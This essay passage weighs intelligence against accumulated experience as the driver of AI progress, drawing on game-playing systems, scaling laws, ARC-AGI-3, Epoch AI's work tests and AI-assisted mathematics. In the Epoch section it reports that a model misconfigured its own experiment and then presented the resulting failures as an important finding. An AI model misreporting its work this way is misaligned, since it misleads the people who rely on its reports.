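The usual reply is that other apes had as much time as we did and accumulated very little. Chimpanzees learn from each other, but no group of them has built up anything like the Netsilik's equipment. Extra experience doesn't make up the difference either. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. She learned to use a spoon but never learned to speak, while the boy began to imitate her food calls.

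Henrich accepts much of this. In his account, useful culture favored individuals who could learn more of it, so bigger brains and richer culture evolved together. But the kind of capacity matters, and young children differ from apes in their capacity to acquire other people's experience. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to apes and to children aged two and a half. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, and far better at learning from a demonstration.

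Bostrom's premise that intelligence made humans dominant is only partly right. Brains were necessary, but after that, human dominance came mostly from accumulated experience. A modern AI system isn't in Franklin's position, though, because its developers train it on a large part of the world's written culture before it does anything.

### The Bitter Lesson

AI developers can vary capacity and experience by factors of millions, which psychologists cannot do with people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), argued from the history of AI in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that breakthroughs came from general methods that could use ever more computation. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a subject into their programs, which he wrote was satisfying and helped at first but eventually held back progress.

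His examples come from several fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

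In each case, more computing power beat knowledge that experts had written down by hand. This supports Kurzweil less than it first appears to, because Sutton names two methods that make good use of computation, search and learning, and learning needs something to learn from. Speech recognition, for example, improved because computers could process more recordings. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had also supplied a great deal of ingenuity, for instance by designing networks that recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. The history supports Sutton's claim that experts should not try to write the knowledge in themselves, but it doesn't show that a machine can do without that knowledge.

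### Millions of games in three days

AlphaGo Zero shows how computation can produce experience. Its network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually finds a better move than the network's initial prediction. After the game, the program adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner, so the next search starts from better predictions.

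AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days and then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A professional who played ten games a day for fifty years would play about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero therefore didn't learn especially quickly if we count games instead of days.

A larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, on 29 million games. David Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also tested its network without search. Practice alone had made the network a very strong player, with a rating of 3,055, roughly level with the program that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Searching through possible moves before each turn raised the rating to 5,185, a level no human could match.

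AlphaZero applied the method to other games.

| Game | Self-play games | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 24 million | 12 hours |
| Go | 140 million | 13 days |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after about four hours of playing against itself. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so in this case experience made up for a thousandfold disadvantage in calculation.

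Better methods can also replace experience. In 2015, a DeepMind program needed 200 million frames, about 38 days of continuous play, for each Atari game it learned. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Weirui Ye and colleagues, 2021) describes EfficientZero, which came close to the same performance after two hours of play, a 500th as much. It learns a model of how the game works and then practises partly by simulating play with that model. This is good evidence that a more capable learner may need far less experience than its predecessors. The games are simple, however, so biologists may not see as large a reduction.

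### Learning from what other people did

Language models get most of their experience second-hand, from text. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how their performance depends on the size of the network and on the amount of text. Their formula is

prediction error = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of adjustable connections in the network and D is the number of text fragments it learns from. The second term is the cost of having too small a network, and the third is the cost of having too little text. The 1.69 remains however large both become, because some of what people write next is unpredictable.

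DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion connections and had learned from 300 billion fragments. According to the formula, its limited size added 0.05 to its error and its shortage of text added 0.25. Hoffmann's team used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a network a quarter of the size, on 1.4 trillion fragments. The two amounts became 0.08 and 0.16, so the total error fell, and Chinchilla scored over seven percentage points higher than Gopher on a broad set of exam questions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) reports errors in the original fit. On its figures, the shortage of text added less to Gopher's error, but still more than twice as much as limited size did.

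Recorded experience was therefore the main limit on Gopher. But network size is only one part of intellectual capacity, and the formula describes only one kind of learner. People do much better with less data. By the age of 13, a child has heard fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt et al., 2023), while GPT-3 learned from over two thousand times as many. The comparison isn't exact, because a child also sees and touches things, but a factor of two thousand leaves plenty of room for a method that learns more from the same data.

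Text also has gaps that better reading can't fill. Doubao (2026), an AI team at the Chinese company ByteDance, points out that even detailed records usually omit the trial and error through which experts reached their results. A cookbook, for example, seldom includes the failed versions of its recipes.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that high-quality human text is running out, and that imitation can't take a machine much beyond the people it imitates. A system trained on human thought from 300 years ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms. To move beyond those terms, it would have had to make predictions, run experiments and observe the results. Silver and Sutton expect future systems to learn from long streams of their own actions, with rewards based on measurements in the world, such as a pupil's exam results or a user's heart rate.

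Silver and Sutton give AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as an early example of learning by experience. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written and generated another 100 million by trial and error, using a program that checks each step. Although Silver and Sutton are two of the strongest advocates of learning by experience, they agree with Kelly that not everything will go that fast. They write that a new drug will still need trials, and that the time these take may act as a natural brake on AI's self-improvement.

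### Practice that a computer can mark

Since 2024, developers have given language models a great deal of practice at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one of the clearest accounts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its developers took a model that had learned only from text and gave it problems without any worked solutions. The model wrote several answers to each problem, and a program marked them. The training then strengthened whatever had led to better answers than the group's average, using the formula

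advantage = (mark − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's marks

Suppose the model writes 16 answers. Four are right and get a mark of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The average mark is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7, so it becomes more likely, and each wrong answer has an advantage of about −0.6, so it becomes less likely. During this training, the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to 71 per cent, and the model began to check its own work and go back over mistakes without anyone showing it how.

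If all 16 answers are wrong, every mark equals the average and the model learns nothing. A learner needs enough capacity to succeed occasionally before practice can help, which is another reason Gua did not learn to talk.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compares language models before and after reinforcement learning, a form of practice. The practised models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved at least as many when given hundreds. This suggests that practice mainly made the models reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. However, the study covers fairly small models with relatively brief training. Longer practice can produce new abilities, as it did in AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play.

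### Unfamiliar games

If skill came entirely from practice, AI systems would do badly at tasks unlike any they had practised. François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to test this, and ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, released the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. Scores depend on how many actions a player takes compared with a typical person, so a program that eventually wins by trying everything will still score badly.

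In the spring, the best models scored under 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By late July another Claude model had reached 30 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 98 per cent.

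ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra became the first model to get close to a perfect score. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went along, and used them to plan its moves. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games.

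The result is the best evidence so far that an AI system can learn something new from less experience than a person needs. However, the comparison was with typical human players. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize originally used the second-best human player as its standard, but changed to more typical play because luck had too much influence. Counting actions also leaves out what each player knew beforehand. Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience, and a model trained on much of the internet and a great many puzzles has very large priors, even if the game is new.

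The same model's scores varied greatly depending on what it could remember. ARC Prize ran the games in two ways. In one, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. In the other, OpenAI's software also preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves.

| Reasoning effort | Score with notes only | Score with earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
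| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The model generally did better the harder it thought when it had only notes to rely on, but extra thought made almost no difference once it could keep its earlier reasoning. In the notes-only runs, it was limited by its ability to retain what it had already seen and worked out, and thinking harder made up for only part of the loss. GPT-6.2 Astra still has this weakness. Its perfect score drops to 70.3 per cent when it has only notes, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

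ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Controlling robots is a less orderly test. In RoboDojo, an AI system controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent, up from 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The model outperformed most systems built specifically for robots. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that physical robots solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap under the model's control, and that the model's skills had improved even on tasks it was not explicitly trained for.

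Dreyfus would not have expected this from a system without a body. General training evidently carries over to some physical skills, so each new one takes less practice to learn. Practice is still needed, because the model fails about a third of the benchmark, and unscrewing a bottle cap takes much less skill than feeling when dough is ready.

### Learning on the job

A new employee gets better at the job over months, but a language model normally doesn't, because its network stays fixed once training ends. It can use what is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, but when the window fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary. Updating the network after every task is possible in principle, but neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones. Researchers use the term continual learning for the missing ability to learn new skills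 while keeping old ones.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrated the problem in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) by imagining a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and gives the next pupil written notes about what went wrong. No pupil would learn to play, however good the notes were. The difficulty is greatest with tacit knowledge, which notes can't fully capture.

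The research group Epoch AI tests whether AI models improve with practice using *Earthborne Rangers*, a complicated and fairly obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. A model plays the opening part of the game ten or more times, taking notes, and only the last attempts count. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that three leading models showed no improvement over 30 attempts and stayed far below an experienced player's score of 20 out of 21. Players lose cards as they get tired, and the day ends when they run out. The expert lost about 0.6 cards a round, a player moving at random lost 3.5, and two of the models still lost 2.1. They also kept choosing the same few decks, although they could have used the unscored games to try others.

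These models had plenty of experience but did not benefit from it. Even when Epoch gave them an expert's written advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 points, although a more detailed guide later helped more. Here the models lacked the capacity to learn from experience, the opposite of what one would expect from Kelly's argument.

Newer models have done better. In September GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one very powerful card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, the profile page of one of the test's designers. Earlier models had used the card without identifying how powerful it was, though the best human player had. Epoch banned the card because it let players skip most of the game. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that by October Claude Opus 5.5 scored 5 points more after ten games than after two in one version of the test, while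 other leading models gained 2 to 3. Epoch had paid 15 people with varying experience to learn the game under similar conditions, for up to 60 hours each. The best models now score above the median person.

An independent audit of an earlier version criticized the test for giving models poor memory tools, and Epoch agrees that the test probably understates what models can learn. The gains show that models can improve by taking notes within a few dozen hours of play, but not that they could keep improving for years, as a surgeon or diplomat does.

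Current models are far behind the best people at *Slay the Spire*, another card game, which takes long practice to play well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98 per cent of games at the basic difficulty but only 17 per cent at the hardest, where top players win about 85 per cent. The game is almost ten years old, so the models could have read a lot about it. In a sequel that came out in 2026, Astra won 35 per cent at the hardest setting and top players about 95 per cent. That setting is easier than the original's, so Astra's win rates in the two games aren't directly comparable, but the model clearly wasn't just repeating advice from players' forums.

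### A first attempt at real work

Unlike games, most jobs don't have scores. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether AI could do the work of Epoch's staff. Researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account, and about the same background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task, without help. The researchers graded the results by the standard they set for colleagues.

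Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 drew a chart cluttered with far too much information even after it was given many examples of Epoch's house style.

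In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of its runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Most experienced researchers would suspect their own setup first, because they have made similar mistakes. But as with Epic's sepsis tool, a careful thinker without that experience could have found the error by asking why so many answers were missing.

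Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data center. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

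Two models with nearly equal scores on standard tests can evidently differ greatly in how well they do a job. thezvi judges GPT-6.2 Astra to have very high intelligence and very low wisdom, because it solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one blogger's impression, but it is consistent with Epoch's results, and it separates intelligence from wisdom, which Bostrom's broad definition of intelligence combines.

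The test can't establish that the models lack experience, even though people usually gain judgement from years in a job. Every model had a single attempt and no feedback, so Epoch measured how well it would do on its first day. A new human recruit might also hand in a cluttered chart, but a colleague would tell her what was wrong with it. Epoch could learn more by giving the models the same kind of correction for several months and checking whether they stopped making the same mistakes.

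## How far does thinking carry in mathematics and in laboratory science?

A mathematician can often check an idea at her desk in an afternoon, but a chemist has to make the compound first, and a doctor may have to follow patients for years. If progress depends on new experience, as Kelly argues, AI should have advanced most where ideas are quick and cheap to check, and so far it has. In 2026 AI systems settled hundreds of long-standing problems in mathematics, while in medicine they have mostly shortened the work done before a drug is first given to patients.

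### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture dates from 1939. One form of it concerns formulas that turn three numbers into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The conjecture is that if such a formula never gives the same output for two different inputs that are very close together, it never gives the same output for any two different inputs. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that he credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

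For inputs x, y and z, and with u short for 1 + xy, the three outputs are

u³z + y²u(3u + 1)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(3u + 1)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

Anyone can check that the formula gives (−1/4, 0, 0) for both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). A slightly longer calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. Because the determinant is never zero, every point has a small region around it in which different inputs give different outputs.

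Trying formulas at random would almost certainly not have found this counterexample. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) counts 1,299 conditions that have to hold at once, against 120 free choices in a typical polynomial of this size. He also explains why the counterexample works. A cubic polynomial with three different roots splits into a linear factor and a quadratic factor in three ways, so three different pairs of factors have the same product. But if the factors change only slightly, one can still tell from the product which root belongs to which factor, so multiplication is reversible for small changes. The conjecture had been open for 87 years, and finding the counterexample required thought but no new observations.

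### Ideas that people had passed over

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart. The best known arrangement was a square grid, scaled so that the unit distance occurs as often as possible. It gives more than n pairs, but the number of pairs divided by n grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that this was true of every arrangement. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, for a fixed ε above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues give a shorter version of the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, with ε about 6 × 10^−38. OpenAI credits one of them, Will Sawin, with raising ε to 0.014.

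Mathematicians can treat the grid as a number system, in which each point is a number with prime factors. A distance turns up often when the matching number has many factors of a suitable kind. Erdős used more and more primes in one number system. The model instead fixed the set of primes and used systems with more and more dimensions, then projected the points onto the plane. This required infinitely many such systems whose points aren't spread too thinly, and Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown how to build them in the 1960s.

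Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, thinks people missed this because a good mathematician was unlikely to spend serious time trying to disprove something Erdős believed, persist with unusual number systems, and also know the relevant theory. Jacob Tsimerman looked for a counterexample using systems with a limited number of dimensions, but made no progress. Sawin explains that the search was discouraging because the natural approach gives exactly Erdős's old figure in any single system, so there is no hint that changing the system would help.

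Timothy Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to find it. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, because someone without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. For the unit distance problem, "Look for a counterexample" is a one-bit hint, and Gowers never considered it when he thought a little about the problem. By this measure, a machine that can explore a million times as many leads needs about 20 fewer bits of hints. Gowers guesses that the unit distance disproof needs few hints, and that a celebrated human proof about a closely related problem needed many more.

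Melanie Matchett Wood believes that suitable experts would have found the counterexample if somebody had brought them together and asked them to look for one. If she is right, the facts were already in print, but breadth, patience and attention were in short supply. Bostrom expects machines to end this kind of shortage. But the model also relied heavily on recorded experience. Without any number theory to read, it would have had to invent much of it first.

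### An exponent that hardly moved for 36 years

The school method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (grids of numbers) takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Dividing larger matrices into blocks and applying his method repeatedly reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.807. For n = 1,024, that means 282 million multiplications instead of 1,074 million. Researchers have continued to lower the exponent since then.

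| Year | Exponent at most | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 2.807 | Strassen's seven multiplications |
| 1987 | 2.479 | Strassen's "laser method" |
| 1990 | 2.376 | Coppersmith and Winograd's stronger version of it |
| Early 2026 | 2.371 | Many refinements of the 1990 version |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | OpenAI's model |

Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, traces the last step back to an obstacle from 1987. Strassen had a small calculation that takes only about q + 1 multiplications but looks like a matrix product worth 2q. If it really were such a product, the exponent would be at most

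3 × log(q + 1) ÷ log(2q)

which is 2.322 when q is 3. But a label that counted columns in one half of the calculation counted rows in the other, so the two halves didn't fit together. Strassen's laser method got round this by discarding part of the structure, which gave a weaker result. The model found a way to make the halves fit when the calculation is repeated many times over. That gives 2.322 from Strassen's own example, and 2.25 from a different starting point, the multiplication of polynomials.

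Li shows that the new step is a lopsided version of the laser method. The tools it needed had therefore existed for nearly forty years, and many able people had been using them. This is strong evidence that thinking was the limit on progress.

People soon improved on the proof. OpenAI had shown that fast methods exist but had not given one. By the end of October, Pass (2026) had written one out in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) proves that the same ingredients cannot give an exponent below 2.25. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no other method can either. For n × n matrices, every method needs at least half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted, as Xataka explains in *Hemos pasado 57 años buscando el 'santo grial' de las multiplicaciones*. Scott Aaronson was most surprised that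 anyone could prove a limit above 2, according to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*.

One step in the November proof is a result about how large a circuit must be to check a list for repeats. Researchers had made almost no progress on limits of this kind since the early 1970s. OpenAI didn't announce the result, and the computer scientists Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found it while reading the paper, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed it.

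### Proofs that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line, apart from some that are easy to find. It describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. The proof runs to 17 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

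The work took about six weeks. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the work towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his grasp of some of the mathematics. In IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026), he says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The Fields medallist James Maynard says that no human yet fully understands the proof.

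Few people expected the proof so soon. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many things that people had already toyed with, whereas Alpöge and Claude's proof looks completely different at first glance. If a closer reading confirms that impression, AI can also find proofs that would need many of Gowers's hints.

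Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof without AI and showed it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it. A computer could check Alpöge's 17 million lines in a day because they were written in Lean.

A proof checker can reliably test every attempted proof without input from the outside world, just as the rules of Go were enough to score AlphaGo Zero's games. This makes it worthwhile to run many attempts at once. Quanta Magazine reports that in September OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and that the agents proved the equations can break down. Lean checked that result too.

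Errors go unnoticed more easily without a checker. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a program that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven papers OpenAI had already reviewed and written, although the main conclusions still held. In October OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error.

Another Millennium Prize problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of this on 26 October. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.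 The other half of the problem is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Computer simulations have long indicated that it does, but this has not yet been proved.

### Old methods in new places

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 families of problems. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, used AI to look for new ideas in 38 of the most prominent families. Some of the proofs contain techniques with no known precedent. It was also common for a proof to apply an established method in a new setting, such as using a 1983 theorem about maps to help with a question in algebra. Xie found no new foundational theory, though very few human papers contain one either. His verdicts are provisional.

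Henry Yuen, who studies quantum computing, had a similar impression of a proof in his field. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the proof starts where his own paper left off and gets further with techniques that specialists in neighbouring subjects probably know.

AI's dependence on a human technique is clearer in work on elliptic curves. These are curves with equations such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and mathematicians look for points on them whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. A line through two such points meets the curve at another, so a few points can generate many more. The rank of a curve is the number of independent points needed to generate all the others this way, not counting points that generate only a finite number on their own. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But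 the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, as Quanta reports in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Larger searches with an old technique can set new records, but nobody knows whether there is a highest rank, and no number of records can prove that there isn't one.

In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company tried other major problems without success, though it didn't spend much on each. The published successes therefore overstate how often AI solves the problems it tries.

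Theoretical physics is close to mathematics when the theory is already fixed and only the calculation remains. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under three dollars. The researchers first marked several of these answers wrong, but the model had found mistakes in the human solutions. However, these calculations were well defined, and cheaper calculation won't help the physicists in Amodei's example determine which of their theories describes the world.

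### Protein shapes and the data behind them

AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI replacing laboratory work. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Measuring one shape can take months or years, because biologists may have to grow crystals of the protein and fire X-rays at them. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. DeepMind has since published predictions for over 200 million proteins.

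*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (John Jumper and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that learned partly from the Protein Data Bank. Laboratories had been adding structures to this database since 1971, and it held about 170,000. At a commonly quoted cost of $100,000 each, repeating those measurements would cost about $17 billion.

The other source was the genetic sequences of related species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often survives only if the other changes to match, so pairs that change together are probably neighbours. AlphaFold became much less accurate when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.

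Rival teams had the same data and did much worse, so AlphaFold's method mattered as well. Its predictions, which draw on fifty years of measurements, now save biologists from making millions more. AlphaFold supports both Bostrom's view that better thinking can get far more out of recorded experience and Kelly's view that somebody has to record the experience first.

Biologists still have to measure some protein structures. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions directly with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (2023). About 10 per cent of the highest-confidence predictions had substantial errors. A drug designer who needs the exact shape of the pocket where a molecule will sit would still want an experiment.

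### Crystals on paper

Kurzweil's favourite example from materials science is GNoME, another DeepMind program. In an essay that Econlib quotes, he writes that people had discovered about 20,000 stable inorganic compounds before November 2023, when GNoME raised the figure "overnight to 421,000". He expects much more intelligent machines to find ideal materials for solar panels, and energy to become almost free.

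The 20,000 compounds were known from experiments, but most of the 421,000 are predictions. Earlier computer searches had already raised the total to about 48,000 by adding predicted compounds. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Amil Merchant and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME makes its predictions. The program changes the elements in known crystals or tries new combinations, and a neural network estimates the energy of each candidate. A slower calculation based on quantum physics then checks the promising ones, and the network learns from the results. Over several rounds, the share of candidates that passed this check rose from under 6 per cent to over 80 per cent.

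A compound counts as stable here if, by calculation, breaking up into other known compounds at absolute zero would not lower its energy. That is useful to know, but a chemist still has to find out how to make the compound, how it behaves at room temperature and what it is good for. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by the time the paper appeared, so many of the predictions are probably sound.

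In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the list of predicted compounds and found "scant evidence" of any that were at once novel, credible and useful. Many were minor variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements such as promethium, which are unsuitable for solar panels. They assessed the list as it stood in 2024, and a useful material may still turn up in it, but Kurzweil had no grounds for counting the predictions as discoveries.

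Even after making a compound, researchers may misidentify it. In 2023, the developers of A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days, most of them new. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues checked the X-ray evidence and concluded that none of the materials was new. In about two thirds of the claimed successes, the robot had probably made a known material in which atoms of different elements share the same positions at random. The prediction method had assumed that each element would occupy its own positions. The experiment was quick, but the developers misinterpreted its results, and a more careful thinker could have avoided that mistake.

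### Simulated cells and simulated patients

Kurzweil's forecast that simulations will replace clinical trials depends on AI simulating protein complexes, then cells, organs and eventually the whole body. The first test is whether AI can predict what happens inside one kind of cell.

Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested seven deep-learning models in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. The data came from experiments in which biologists increased the activity of single genes and pairs of genes in cells, then measured the activity of thousands of others. Each model had to predict the effects of pairs it had not seen. Its predictions were compared with the sum of the two single-gene effects. If one gene raised a third gene's activity by 2 units and another raised it by 3, the sum predicted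 an increase of 5. Every model predicted less accurately than this sum, although several had first learned from data on millions of cells.

The researchers also used later models to predict the effects of altering unfamiliar single genes. Data from large collections of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, while data from other experiments that had altered genes helped more, as the example of exercise and cheerfulness would suggest.

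Later work is more favorable to the models. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, Henry Miller and colleagues (2025) argue that common scoring methods miss real successes, and that several models beat simple averages when better methods are used. But a model that predicts better than an average in one type of cell is very far from predicting which patients a drug will help.

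Regulators already accept simulations for narrower purposes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed developers of automatic insulin pumps to test their software on 300 simulated people with diabetes instead of on animals. The simulator relied on detailed measurements of meal absorption in about 200 real people, and the pumps still had to pass trials in patients. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to replace much animal testing, but not human trials, with computer models and laboratory-grown tissue, beginning with antibody drugs. In January 2026 the FDA and its European counterpart published shared principles for using AI in drug development, under which developers have to justify each use of AI as a source of evidence.

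Simulation can also make human trials smaller. The European Medicines Agency accepted one such method in 2022, in which a model trained on past patients predicts how each participant would fare without the drug. If those predictions have a correlation of r with the real outcomes, then

patients needed = original number × (1 − r²)

If predicted and actual patient outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, a trial that would otherwise need 400 patients needs only 300. Reducing it to 40 would require a correlation of about 0.95. The number needed reaches zero only if the predictions are perfect, and even then someone has to take the drug, because researchers can't learn what it does from records of untreated patients.

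The Econlib post that quotes Kurzweil raises a different objection, that the FDA will delay progress. If so, the delay would be evidence about regulation, not about a need for experience. But a doctor commenting on the post asked how he would know the right dose, or whether a drug worked at all, without the later trials, and changing the law would not give him that information.

### Drugs that have reached patients

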